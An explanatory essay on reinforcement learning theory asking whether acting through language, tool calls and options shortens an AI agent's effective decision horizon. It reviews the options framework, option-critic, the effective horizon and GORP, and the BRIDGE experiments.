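# Language-level actions as a way to shorten an AI agent's decision horizon

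## What does it mean for an agent to have a shorter decision horizon?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting repeatedly in an environment, such as a video game, a web browser, a robot's body or a folder of computer code. How hard a task is to learn depends a great deal on how many decisions the agent must make before the first sign of success. An agent that plays a game through its joystick may make tens of thousands of decisions before it earns any reward. A language model that writes "chop down a tree", and leaves the walking and swinging to other software, may reach a similar goal in a few dozen. One explanation for the success of language agents at long tasks is that language is a form of temporal abstraction, which lets an agent treat behaviour that lasts many steps as a single action. On this view, fewer choices matter, so trial and error becomes practical.

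### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as an arrangement of pieces on a board, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which is very often zero. ("Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.) The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the agent learns by changing this policy to collect more reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon.

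One way a long horizon makes learning harder is by making exploration harder, because the agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from one. With A possible actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences, and perhaps only one earns a reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) that in the worst case any learning algorithm must try about half of those sequences to have an even chance of finding the best policy. With three actions and 50 steps per sequence, that takes roughly 10^25 steps of play.

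When an agent receives a reward, it must work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this credit assignment problem back to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and illustrates it with a tiny maze in which the first move alone determines the outcome. Most learning methods use recency as a rule of thumb, so they reinforce whatever the agent did just before the reward, even though only the first move mattered. Each extra step adds another action that could receive the credit and makes the right one harder to identify.

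However, the worst case is a poor guide to how algorithms perform in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues found that two standard algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the setting behind the 10^25 figure. They explain the gap with the "effective horizon", which is roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively if it judges everything beyond that point by playing at random. Freeway's effective horizon is at most 10.2, compared with a raw horizon of 50. So even in games without language, the number of steps can be a misleading measure of difficulty.

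A very long horizon doesn't make learning impossible either. OpenAI Five learned the team strategy game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a game of Dota 2 at about 20,000 steps, compared with around 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. The agent was tabula-rasa, meaning that it started with random behaviour and learned only from its own experience. But training took ten months, and the team made the problem easier by hand. The reward included signals for gathering resources and for characters dying as well as for winning, and scripts decided which items to buy. A sensible argument for language-level actions is therefore that long horizons increase the computation needed for learning, though enough computing power can sometimes meet that need.

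### What a language model adds

A large language model reads text and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. To turn the model into an agent, developers let some of its output have effects, usually through tool calls. A tool call is text in a fixed format that other software executes, such as a search query or an instruction to run a program. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) describes the common loop, in which the model reasons about the current state, takes one action, observes the result and chooses again. Each cycle is called a turn.

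Such an agent has a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible actions before any training on the task, so its first actions are not random. Faced with a locked door, a pretrained model will give most of the probability to looking for a key, while an agent starting from scratch is as likely to walk into the wall. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning had been missing priors, and that they can come from a source unrelated to reinforcement learning. Yao also concedes that language pretraining gave worse priors for controlling computers and playing video games than for conversation, because those activities are less like the text on the internet.

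A good prior may not be enough for effective exploration. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) call pretrained models "rich action priors" that make exploration efficient from the start, but point out that these models explore by varying one token at a time. This can fail when many tokens must be right before any reward arrives. They propose exploring among longer units of behaviour instead, which is a form of temporal abstraction.

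### Several things called a horizon

Researchers count an agent's steps in different units, so "short horizon" means little without the unit.

The finest unit for measuring a decision horizon is the primitive action, the smallest action an environment accepts, such as one key press or one motor command. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for a whole tool call, which it contrasts with a textual subgoal that takes several calls to complete. Under the narrower definition, a tool call is a language-level action, meaning an action expressed as a sentence, plan step, piece of code or tool call, which other machinery carries out as many primitive actions.

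Work on training language agents often measures the horizon in turns. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, treats an entire tool call as one action and gives reward only at the end of the run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts the usual length of a run at 10 to more than 100 turns. One setup it cites, on a benchmark of real software repairs, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens per turn.

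Counting tokens gives a far larger number for the same behaviour. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) defines an "effective action horizon" as the total number of generated tokens, which is unrelated to Laidlaw's measure despite the similar name. The unit also changes the kind of problem. *SeeUPO* (2026) observes that answering a question in one response is a long sequential process if one counts tokens, but a single decision if one counts responses. Most tokens never reach the environment. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured small models in four test environments and found that the rest of the output was reasoning once they set aside the tokens of the action itself, which made up less than 16% of the output, and about 4% for one model in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

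The discount factor γ sets a different sort of horizon. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner multiplies a future reward by it once for each step of delay. Future rewards therefore count over roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five used γ = 1 − 1/6300, which gives a horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 14 minutes of play. The designers choose γ, so this horizon describes how far ahead the learner looks, which may be more or less than the task requires.

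The argument about language concerns decision depth, the number of successive choices in a task that materially change whether it succeeds. This is the hardest of these quantities to measure, but *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a useful attempt. The study stopped a web-search question-answering agent at 294 points across 70 questions, sampled alternative actions at each point, and let the agent finish deterministically. At more than half of the points, the choice of action made almost no difference to the final reward. At around 10%, it made a large difference, with a standard deviation in reward above 0.4. That is about thirty highly critical points across 70 questions, or fewer than one per question.

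Shen and colleagues drew the alternatives for this measurement from the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't count choices that the model never gets wrong or choices made after the run can no longer succeed. Decision depth measured this way therefore depends on both the task and the model. A stronger model can face fewer real choices in the same task, even if the size of its actions stays the same.

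### One repair, counted four ways

Suppose an agent has to fix a billing program that fails one test. In the test, an invoice dated 31 January and payable in one month should be due on 28 February, but the program returns 3 March. The agent runs the test, searches for the function that computes due dates, opens it, and opens the date helper it calls. It searches for other code that uses the helper, reads one of the results, edits the helper and reruns the test, which passes. It then runs all the tests and finds that a different one now fails, so it reads that test, revises the edit and runs all the tests again. They pass, and the agent stops.

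The counts below are illustrative; they come from no experiment.

| Unit | Count | What one unit is here |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 1,200 | one key press, if the agent had to type and navigate by keyboard |
| Tokens | 5,000 | one piece of a word, mostly in the model's reasoning |
| Tool calls | 12 | one search, file opened, edit or test run |
| Consequential choices | 3 | a decision that could have sunk the repair |

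The three choices that matter are to attribute the bug to the helper rather than the function that calls it or the test, to replace a date that doesn't exist with the last day of the month, and to run the full set of tests instead of stopping at the first pass. Few competent programmers would have hesitated over the other steps. The job is small by current standards, with under a fifth of the turns in the software setup that Zhang cites.

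Whether steps are counted in tool calls or tokens matters when training on this episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward twelve tool calls away keeps about 89% of its value, while a reward 5,000 tokens away keeps about 10^-22 of it. Setting γ to 1 removes the decay but doesn't determine which actions deserve credit. If the agent botches the edit and the repair fails, a method that scores the episode as a whole will penalise the sound searches and test runs along with the edit.

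The difference looks even larger for exploration. A keyboard with 50 keys allows about 10^2039 different sequences of 1,200 presses, while three choices with three plausible options each allow 27. Most of this reduction comes from the language model, which gives almost all possible sentences a negligible probability. Grouping key presses into larger actions contributes very little by itself. A tool call of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 forms, and twelve such calls in a row can take more than 10^1,100, so an agent that picked its sentences at random would do no better than one that picked its keys at random. Larger actions leave fewer decisions that could be credited for an outcome, but they make exploration tractable only when combined with a prior or a short fixed menu of skills.

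### The argument in four premises

Parts of the argument are older than today's language agents. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) had one policy issue written instructions and another carry out each instruction over many low-level actions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating the argument formally, in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*. They split an agent's shortfall from the best possible policy into what it loses by discarding some actions in advance and what it fails to learn about the actions it kept. Their theorems show that a smaller set of useful actions lowers the number of demonstrations needed to discard the rest, and that longer-lasting actions speed up the learning that follows. They mostly assume that the set of abstract actions is small, because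 one skill serves many tasks. The arithmetic above suggests that, for free text, this assumption depends on the prior over text.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Each language-level action covers many primitive actions.
2. A controller, the component that turns a language-level action into primitive actions, carries it out reliably.
3. The model's prior leaves only a few plausible options at each choice.
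4. The difficulty of learning a task follows the number of real choices in it, more than the number of primitive actions.

If all four hold, an agent that acts in language can learn long tasks with less training than an agent that starts with no prior knowledge and acts through key presses would need.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, so the interesting question is how much it helps. Evidence on this comes from past work with options (temporally extended actions with rules for where they may start and when they stop) and from any experiment that gives the same model larger and smaller actions. Premise 2 was the hard part to satisfy in systems before 2020 that used language to command learned skills, and it is most doubtful when the skill that carries out an instruction fails.

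Premises 1 and 3 offer competing explanations for an agent's success. The best-known example is the agents that reached the diamond in the game Minecraft, whose success could be due to language or to pretraining. Premise 3 also depends on where the real choices occur in generated text, perhaps at a few "forking tokens" where the model's prediction of the next token is highly uncertain.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which also faces the most tests: how much temporal abstraction reduces the learning needed, in theory and in experiments; whether training methods treat a sentence as one action; and whether the time a human needs for a task is any guide to how many choices an agent faces in it. Even if the premise is right, some tasks may contain a great many real choices at any level of description, and by the same premise those tasks would stay long for an agent that acts in language.

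## What did the options framework promise, and what did it deliver?

Researchers in reinforcement learning wanted to give agents actions that last many steps long before language agents existed. Since 1999, the standard way to represent such an action has been as an option. Researchers' attempts to improve learning with options are a good guide to what larger actions do without a language model.

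Forerunners of options include macro-operators, fixed sequences of primitive actions that planning programs had used since the 1970s. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys later forerunners under the heading of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the study of agents that decide at more than one timescale. In feudal learning (1993), a "manager" policy sets subgoals for "worker" policies and rewards the workers for reaching them. In MAXQ (1998), a designer divides the task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and the agent learns to carry out each one.

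### An option and its value

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π chooses primitive actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. For an option called "open the door", I contains only states with a door, π is a policy for reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and β is 1 once the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step.

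Sutton and colleagues prove that when an agent in any Markov decision process chooses from a fixed set of options and follows each one until it stops, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. The proof needs only that the starting state and the option together determine the probabilities of where the option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect. Standard planning and learning methods therefore apply almost unchanged.

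The value of starting option o in state s, and choosing the best options from then on, satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one state in terms of the values of later ones:

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k · max Q(s′, o′) ]

Here k is the number of primitive actions the option takes, s′ is the state where it stops, the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The first term is the reward collected while the option runs, and the second is the value of what comes next, discounted for the k steps that have passed.

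Options reduce the number of updates needed to propagate a reward's value back to the starting state, but they don't reduce how much the reward is discounted. Because of the factor γ^k, the discount still applies once per primitive action, however few options the agent takes to reach the reward. Discounting once per tool call, as in the billing example, therefore changes the objective as well as the unit of counting, since rewards that follow a ten-hour test run are then discounted no more than those that follow a ten-second one.

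### Four rooms and eight options

Sutton and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid of four rooms joined by four doorways. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it slips in another direction. Each room has two options, one for each of its doorways, which follow the shortest path to that doorway from any cell in the room. The goal is one of the doorways, with a value of 1, and γ is 0.9. The agent plans by value iteration. It starts with a value of zero everywhere except at the goal, then repeatedly recomputes the value of every cell from the values of the cells its actions lead to.

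Suppose for simplicity that the agent never slips, and that a cell is five steps from a doorway, which is seven steps from the goal. On the first update, the option from the doorway to the goal gives the doorway a value of 0.9^7, or about 0.48. On the second, the option from the cell to the doorway gives the cell a value of 0.9^5 × 0.48, or about 0.28. With primitive actions, value spreads one cell per update, so the cell would stay at zero until the twelfth update. In the actual experiment, where the agent could slip, two updates with the options were enough to find an optimal policy for the whole grid.

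This example favors options because its goal is a place where options end. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task. With primitive actions added, the value estimates spread outward from the goal one cell at a time for two updates, reached a doorway, and then spread room by room. By the fourth update, they were close to correct everywhere. An agent that learned by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with options than without, even in its first episode.

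An agent that runs every option to its end can take more steps than necessary, though. In a navigation task with seven landmarks and an option for travelling to each, the best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. An agent that dropped its current option whenever another looked better took 474, while the best route using primitive actions took 425. Sutton and colleagues prove that dropping options in this way never makes a policy worse, but the agent has to keep checking for a better option, so it loses some of the benefit of deciding rarely.

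### Where do options come from?

In all these examples, people had written the options. Sutton and colleagues also show how an agent can learn the policy for an option once it has a subgoal, but they don't say where the subgoals should come from. Bottlenecks such as doorways are an obvious choice. Klissarov and colleagues describe an early method that scores each state by how reliably it appears in successful runs and not in failed ones. But an agent needs some successful runs before it can compute that score, so the method does little to help it find the first reward.

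In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) tried to learn options without subgoals. Their agent simultaneously learns the policies inside its options, when to stop each option, and how to choose among them, adjusting all three to increase the task reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. Agents with eight options beat an earlier agent without options on three of four Atari games. In the four-room grid, options tended to stop near doorways, although no one had told the agent that doorways mattered.

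But the options also shrank as training went on. At each state, the update for the stopping rule compares the value of continuing with the current option, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again, V(s). If continuing is worth less, the option becomes more likely to stop there. When V(s) is the value of the best available option, Q(s, o) can never exceed it, so the update can only make an option stop sooner. If this continues, options eventually last only one step. The task reward doesn't counteract this, because primitive actions alone can solve any Markov decision process.

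Learned options can also fail in the opposite direction. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains that the same update can suppress a weaker option before the agent has explored it properly. This often leaves the agent using a single option for the whole task, which is equivalent to following an ordinary policy.

Most repairs reward or penalise the agent for something other than its performance on the task. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 in favour of continuing the current option. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) penalises the agent with a "deliberation cost" each time it switches options, and *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* rewards it for having options that behave differently from one another. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) instead has each option learn to attend to particular features, which limits where the agent uses it. Researchers are still working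 on the problem, and *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed switching penalty with one that the agent learns for each state and option. The need for such additions suggests that reward from a single task contains too little information about what makes a good option.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the improvement from options comes from long-lasting actions. They took the four-room grid, where option-critic performs better as the number of options grows, and forced the agent to choose a new option after every step. If long-lasting actions were the source of the improvement, it should have vanished. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal, capped at 1,000, in a version where the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step.

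| Number of options | Agent learns when to stop | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Liu and Jing attribute the improvement to redundancy. The policy inside an option tended to settle on the first action that looked good, and in a typical option that action was wrong in about 60% of states. Adding options didn't make any individual option better, but it reduced the chance that all of them were wrong in the same state from 59% to 4%. A little random exploration inside a single option had a similar effect, cutting the average from 307 steps to 55 in the original version of the task. The finding concerns stopping rules learned from reward, mostly in one small grid, so it isn't evidence against the options that Sutton and colleagues wrote by hand. It does mean that a rising score in a system with options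 is weak evidence for temporal abstraction.

### Good options at the wrong time

Even perfect options can make learning slower. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) gave an agent four perfect options, one for each doorway in the four-room grid, and kept the primitive actions available. The agent started in the upper-left room and had to reach a goal near the lower-right corner. It did much worse than an agent with no options.

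The cause was exploration. Until the agent first finds the goal, it chooses at random, and every option it chooses carries it back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. It has four moves and four options, so it picks five moves in a row only about one time in 32, and those moves must also be in the right directions. When Jong and colleagues withheld the options for the first 20 episodes, or made them unavailable in the goal's room, the agent learned faster than one without options.

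Jong and colleagues also questioned the evidence for earlier methods of discovering options. These methods typically learned an option's policy by experience replay, in which the agent reuses stored experience for further updates. They let one agent create doorway options this way after 20 episodes, while another applied the same number of replay updates to its ordinary value estimates. The two agents improved equally. In another test, the agents began with high estimates for every action, a standard way to force thorough exploration. Options then made no difference, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try each inferior action until that action's estimate fell.

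Removing actions did help. One agent could use only doorway options outside the goal's room and only primitive moves inside it. It learned very quickly because it no longer had to make decisions in most of the grid's 104 cells. This result bears most directly on language agents, which often cannot control the joystick or keyboard directly. Replacing primitive actions reduces the number of decisions they have to make, which merely adding larger actions may not do. However, the solution may require a move that no instruction covers. The agent in the grid avoided this problem only because Jong and colleagues knew which room the goal was in.

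### Is it the training or the exploring?

A hierarchy could make it easier for an agent to learn from experience, because each reward has to be traced back through fewer decisions, or it could lead the agent to better experience. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these two effects, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze or push blocks. In their main system, a higher-level policy picked a target location every ten steps and a lower-level policy moved the joints to reach it. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress in ten million steps.

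Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary "shadow" agent, which chose joint movements at every step. It learned from a mixture of its own experience (70%) and the hierarchical agent's (30%). Once they also let it learn from the sum of three steps' reward at a time, it roughly matched the hierarchical agent, though it did slightly worse in the maze task. So learning in terms of larger actions had little advantage of its own, and simply summing rewards over a few steps could provide most of that advantage.

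Nachum and colleagues next built two agents with no hierarchy that explored in longer stretches. One alternated between a policy that pursued reward and a policy that walked to random locations. The other switched at random among five policies that all pursued reward. Each performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They conclude that the main benefit of hierarchy on these tasks was better exploration.

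This weakens the credit-assignment argument for language, but only for actions of modest length. Summing reward over three steps may stand in for an action that lasts ten steps, but it is a poor substitute for one that covers a thousand key presses. Nachum and colleagues studied only options of fixed length, and they didn't test whether skills learned on one task help with another. Still, both their result and Jong's indicate that the effect of larger actions depends heavily on where those actions lead an agent that hasn't yet learned what to do. In a language agent, the prior mostly determines where they lead.

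### Option discovery now

Klissarov and colleagues sort the methods for discovering options into fifteen families. Nine use the agent's own experience, two use recorded data and four use large pretrained models. They even count a single network with only implicit options as hierarchical. Yet they write that it is still unclear what makes a temporal structure good, and warn that finding one can take more experience and computation than solving the task without it. The effort is worthwhile if the agent can reuse its options across many tasks or get them from existing knowledge.

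Skills can be learned from recorded behaviour. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) splits recordings of Minecraft play into skills such as getting wood and gathering stone, without labels for actions or rewards. It then groups recurring sequences of skills into larger routines. A person still has to set the maximum number of skills, and there is only proof-of-concept evidence that the routines speed up later learning.

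Language is a much larger source of useful subgoals. Phrases such as "open the door" and "run the tests" describe stretches of behaviour that people found worth naming, so an agent that acts in language can use subgoals that people have spent a very long time finding. This is probably the best reason to expect language to succeed where option discovery has struggled.

### A sentence is not yet an option

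Like an option, a sentence is a single choice that can cover any number of primitive actions, can be strung together with others, and often names a subgoal. But Klissarov and colleagues class natural language as a way of identifying an option, and something else must turn the identifier into behaviour. A sentence provides none of the three parts in the 1999 definition. For example, it has no initiation set, because a model can write "open the door" in a room that has no door, and its policy has to come from the controller.

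The equations of the options framework apply only if the starting state and the option determine the probabilities of what happens next. If the controller is still learning, or interprets an instruction using earlier messages that the state doesn't include, the same instruction in the same state can amount to different actions at different times.

The lack of a termination rule may be the most serious gap. "Open the door" at least implies an ending, although some component has to detect that the door is open. "Look for iron" has no clear ending if there is no iron nearby, and "improve this code" never has one. Some tool calls do end clearly, such as a test run, which stops when the program exits. But no program exits when an agent has finished "fix the due-date bug". In the billing example, the agent could have stopped too early, at the first pass. In a well-made option, β would have determined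 when to stop, but an agent that acts in sentences has to decide for itself.

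## How much learning does temporal abstraction save?

Even if a controller carries out every instruction perfectly and always stops at the right moment, larger actions can save an agent anywhere from no learning to an enormous amount. The savings depend on what makes the task hard and how many instructions the agent has to choose from.

### Counting the sequences

An agent that can move in four directions for 100 steps has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 1.6 × 10^60. If only one of them earns a reward, the agent has almost no chance of finding it at random. Suppose the agent instead chooses among 20 instructions that each last 20 steps, and one series of five instructions leads to the reward. There are only 20^5 such series, or 3.2 million, and a simulator can try them all.

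A menu of b instructions that each last k steps allows b^(T/k) sequences over T steps, compared with A^T sequences of primitive actions. The menu makes the search smaller only if b is less than A^k. Here A^k is 4^20, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible 20-step sequences, and even a very long menu would make the search smaller. This menu includes only 20 of those sequences. The whole saving comes from omitting the rest, so a menu that listed them all would save nothing, even though the agent would still make only five decisions.

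Free text without a prior fails this test, much as random tool calls did in the billing example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token sentence can take about 10^47 forms. It would have to cover at least 79 moves to avoid enlarging the search, but here it covers only 20. With a prior, the result depends on the probability the model gives the right sentence. If that probability is one half on each of the five turns, the agent needs 32 attempts on average, but if it is one in a thousand, the agent needs about 10^15, which is again infeasible.

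These counts describe the worst case, in which the agent learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. An agent that recognises places it has been before can do much better. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound for R-MAX, an algorithm that seeks out actions it hasn't tried. In an environment without randomness, R-MAX needs at most about S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves and 100 steps, that is 40,000 steps. The instructions save a factor of about 10^53 over blind search, but they can't save nearly as much over R-MAX.

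### A menu that helps exploration can slow learning

After finding the reward, the agent must still learn from it. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) measure the difficulty of exploration and learning separately, for deterministic environments that reward only reaching the goal. Their exploration difficulty depends on how rarely random play reaches the goal. Their learning difficulty is the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. They multiply the two because value spreads back from the goal by one action per round of updates, as in the four-room grid, and each round has to cover every action in every state.

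Applied to the example above, the two measures give very different pictures of the same menu.

| | Four moves | 20 instructions | Moves and instructions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the shortest solution | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Sequences of that length | 1.6 × 10^60 | 3.2 million | 8.0 million |
| Learning difficulty | 400 | 100 | 120 |

The instructions make the search easier by dozens of orders of magnitude, but they make learning from experience only about four times easier. The break-even point is also different for learning, where replacing the moves with a menu of b instructions helps only if b is less than A × k, which is 80 here. With 1,000 instructions, the agent would still find the goal far sooner than with moves alone, but it would take longer to learn from its experience.

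Li and colleagues prove that in some environments, skills make exploration easier but learning harder. They conclude that skills are better suited to improving exploration, which agrees with what Nachum and colleagues found with simulated robots. Li and colleagues' measure treats every action as unrelated to the others. A language model can generalise between similar sentences, so its effective number of actions may be smaller than the number of possible sentences.

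Keeping the primitive actions alongside the instructions adds little to the search when the instructions lead to the goal, but a great deal when they don't. If the goal is ten moves away and no instruction goes there, the agent has to find one sequence among 24^10, or 6 × 10^13. Without the instructions, it would have had about a million to search. Jong and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with their doorway options.

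Temporal abstraction can't shorten some tasks much. Li and colleagues prove that in certain environments, any set of macro-operators makes both exploration and learning harder. In these environments, the solutions from different starting positions are close to random strings of actions, with few recurring sequences worth turning into a single action. Li and colleagues call such solutions incompressible. They tested 31 sets of macro-operators in each of four environments: two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle, and a 2×2 Rubik's cube. The best set helped less where solutions were less compressible, though four environments are not many to establish a trend.

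An instruction can be more flexible than a macro-operator, because the controller that carries it out can adapt to the situation. "Walk to the wall" takes three steps in one room and twelve in another, so a single instruction covers many sequences of moves. One skill that solves the task from every starting position would reduce the learning difficulty to the number of primitive actions plus one. But an agent whose only instruction is "win the game" has an easy task because someone else has already built a controller that can win, so any estimate of the learning saved has to include the work of building that controller.

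### When is a long task easy to learn?

Many long tasks are much easier than the number of sequences suggests. The effective horizon, which put the first 50 steps of Freeway at 10.2 or less, is an attempt to explain why. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a deliberately simple learning algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. GORP builds up a list of T actions, one at a time:

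1. Take every possible sequence of k actions in turn, starting from the current step.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each episode, repeat the actions already on the list, take the k actions, and then act at random until the end.
3. Average the reward that those m episodes collect from the current step onwards.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average, and add only its first action to the list.
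5. Move on to the next step and start again, until the list has T actions.

The cost is easy to work out. There are T rounds, with A^k sequences in each round, m episodes for each sequence and T steps in each episode, which makes T² × A^k × m steps in total. Since m can also be written as A raised to the power log_A m, the total is T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

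H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP then needs T²A^H steps. If looking one action ahead is enough in the 100-step example with four moves, and 64 episodes per action give a reliable average, then H is 1 + 3 = 4. GORP would need about 2.6 million steps, even though there are 10^60 sequences.

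Whether looking a short way ahead is enough depends heavily on how the environment gives out reward. Laidlaw and colleagues compare three cases, including sparse and dense rewards. In the sparse case, one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing. After a correct first action, random play succeeds on average only once in A^(T−1) attempts, so GORP rarely identifies that action as correct, and H is about T. In the dense case, every correct action earns a reward of 1 until the agent makes a mistake. A correct first action is therefore rewarded immediately, and H barely grows with T.

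Surprisingly, H stays just as low in the delayed case, where the agent earns the same total as in the dense case but receives all of it at the end of the episode. GORP scores whole episodes, so it makes no difference when the reward arrives within one. A long delay before the reward therefore need not make a task hard to learn. Similarly, for comparing attempts at an exam, a mark out of 100 at the end works as well as a tick after every question, but a result that is "pass" only for a perfect paper is almost useless.

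This counts against the fourth premise of the argument about language, that difficulty follows the number of real choices. All three tasks contain T real choices, since one wrong action at any point loses the agent reward. Yet the number of steps needed is exponential in T for the sparse task and modest for the other two. The difference depends on whether a good choice still improves the result when the agent plays badly afterwards, which decision depth does not measure.

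Larger actions could still help in a way the premise doesn't account for. After an agent has collected some wood, random key presses will almost never produce a pickaxe, but random instructions from a sensible menu sometimes will. An agent that continues with instructions might therefore learn that collecting wood was useful, while one that continues with key presses would see no difference between having wood and not having it.

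### A test on 155 environments

To test whether the effective horizon describes real learning, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 environments without randomness: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of generated game levels and 33 from the simple grid worlds of MiniGrid. For each one, they computed a complete table of states, actions and rewards, so they could calculate bounds on the effective horizon and know for certain when a policy was optimal. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for up to five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them, and DQN in 117.

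| Prediction of the steps needed | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical error for PPO | Rank correlation with DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, from A^T | 0.24 | factor of 7.2 × 10^10 | 0.15 |
| Effective horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 | factor of 31 | 0.74 |

A factor of 31 is still a large error for anyone planning a training run, but the effective horizon ranked the environments for PPO about as well as DQN's actual results did (0.77). In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could behave optimally just by choosing, at each step, the action with the best average result if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

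Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a language agent's situation, because it changes only the prior. They started PPO from a pretrained policy in 82 of the environments. The Atari policies had learned from recordings of people playing, and the Procgen policies from other levels. They recalculated the effective horizon with the pretrained policy in place of random play, then compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.57. The worst-case formula predicts no change, because A and T don't depend on the starting policy. In a separate test that added intermediate rewards, the correlations were 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

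So a prior can make a task easier to learn even if the actions stay the same size. However, the effective horizon was better at ranking the effects of pretraining than at estimating their size. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.7, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of 2.2. These priors also came from the same games or the same kind of level, so the results don't show whether a prior from text is as useful, which is the question for the Minecraft agents.

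The measure has other limits. Calculating it requires a full table of the environment, which nobody has for a web browser or a code repository. The environments in BRIDGE also last only 10 to 200 steps, although GORP remained competitive in full-length Atari games, where it beat both PPO and DQN in two games out of seven and one of them in three more.

The effective horizon's most interesting failure is on the game Pong. For a version lasting 30 steps, it predicts about 5 billion steps of training. GORP took more than 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO and DQN learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in every rally, while GORP had to work out each step separately. If so, an ordinary neural network can get some of the benefit of a reusable skill without explicit larger actions.

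GORP also relies on returning to exactly the same state by repeating the same actions, which is impossible in a random environment. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the BRIDGE environments random by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 environments, so they replaced GORP with SQIRL, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the result of random play from any state, so it can learn from states it sees only once.

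The new definition of the effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), again minimised over k, where Δ is the smallest gap in estimated value between the best action and the next best. When this gap is small, the agent needs many samples to tell a good action from a slightly worse one. SQIRL solved 69 environments, while PPO solved 96 and DQN 76. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that neither solved. This suggests that a short search followed by random play explains much of what these algorithms achieve in random environments too, although the researchers had to tune SQIRL's settings separately for each environment.

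### The price of a fixed menu

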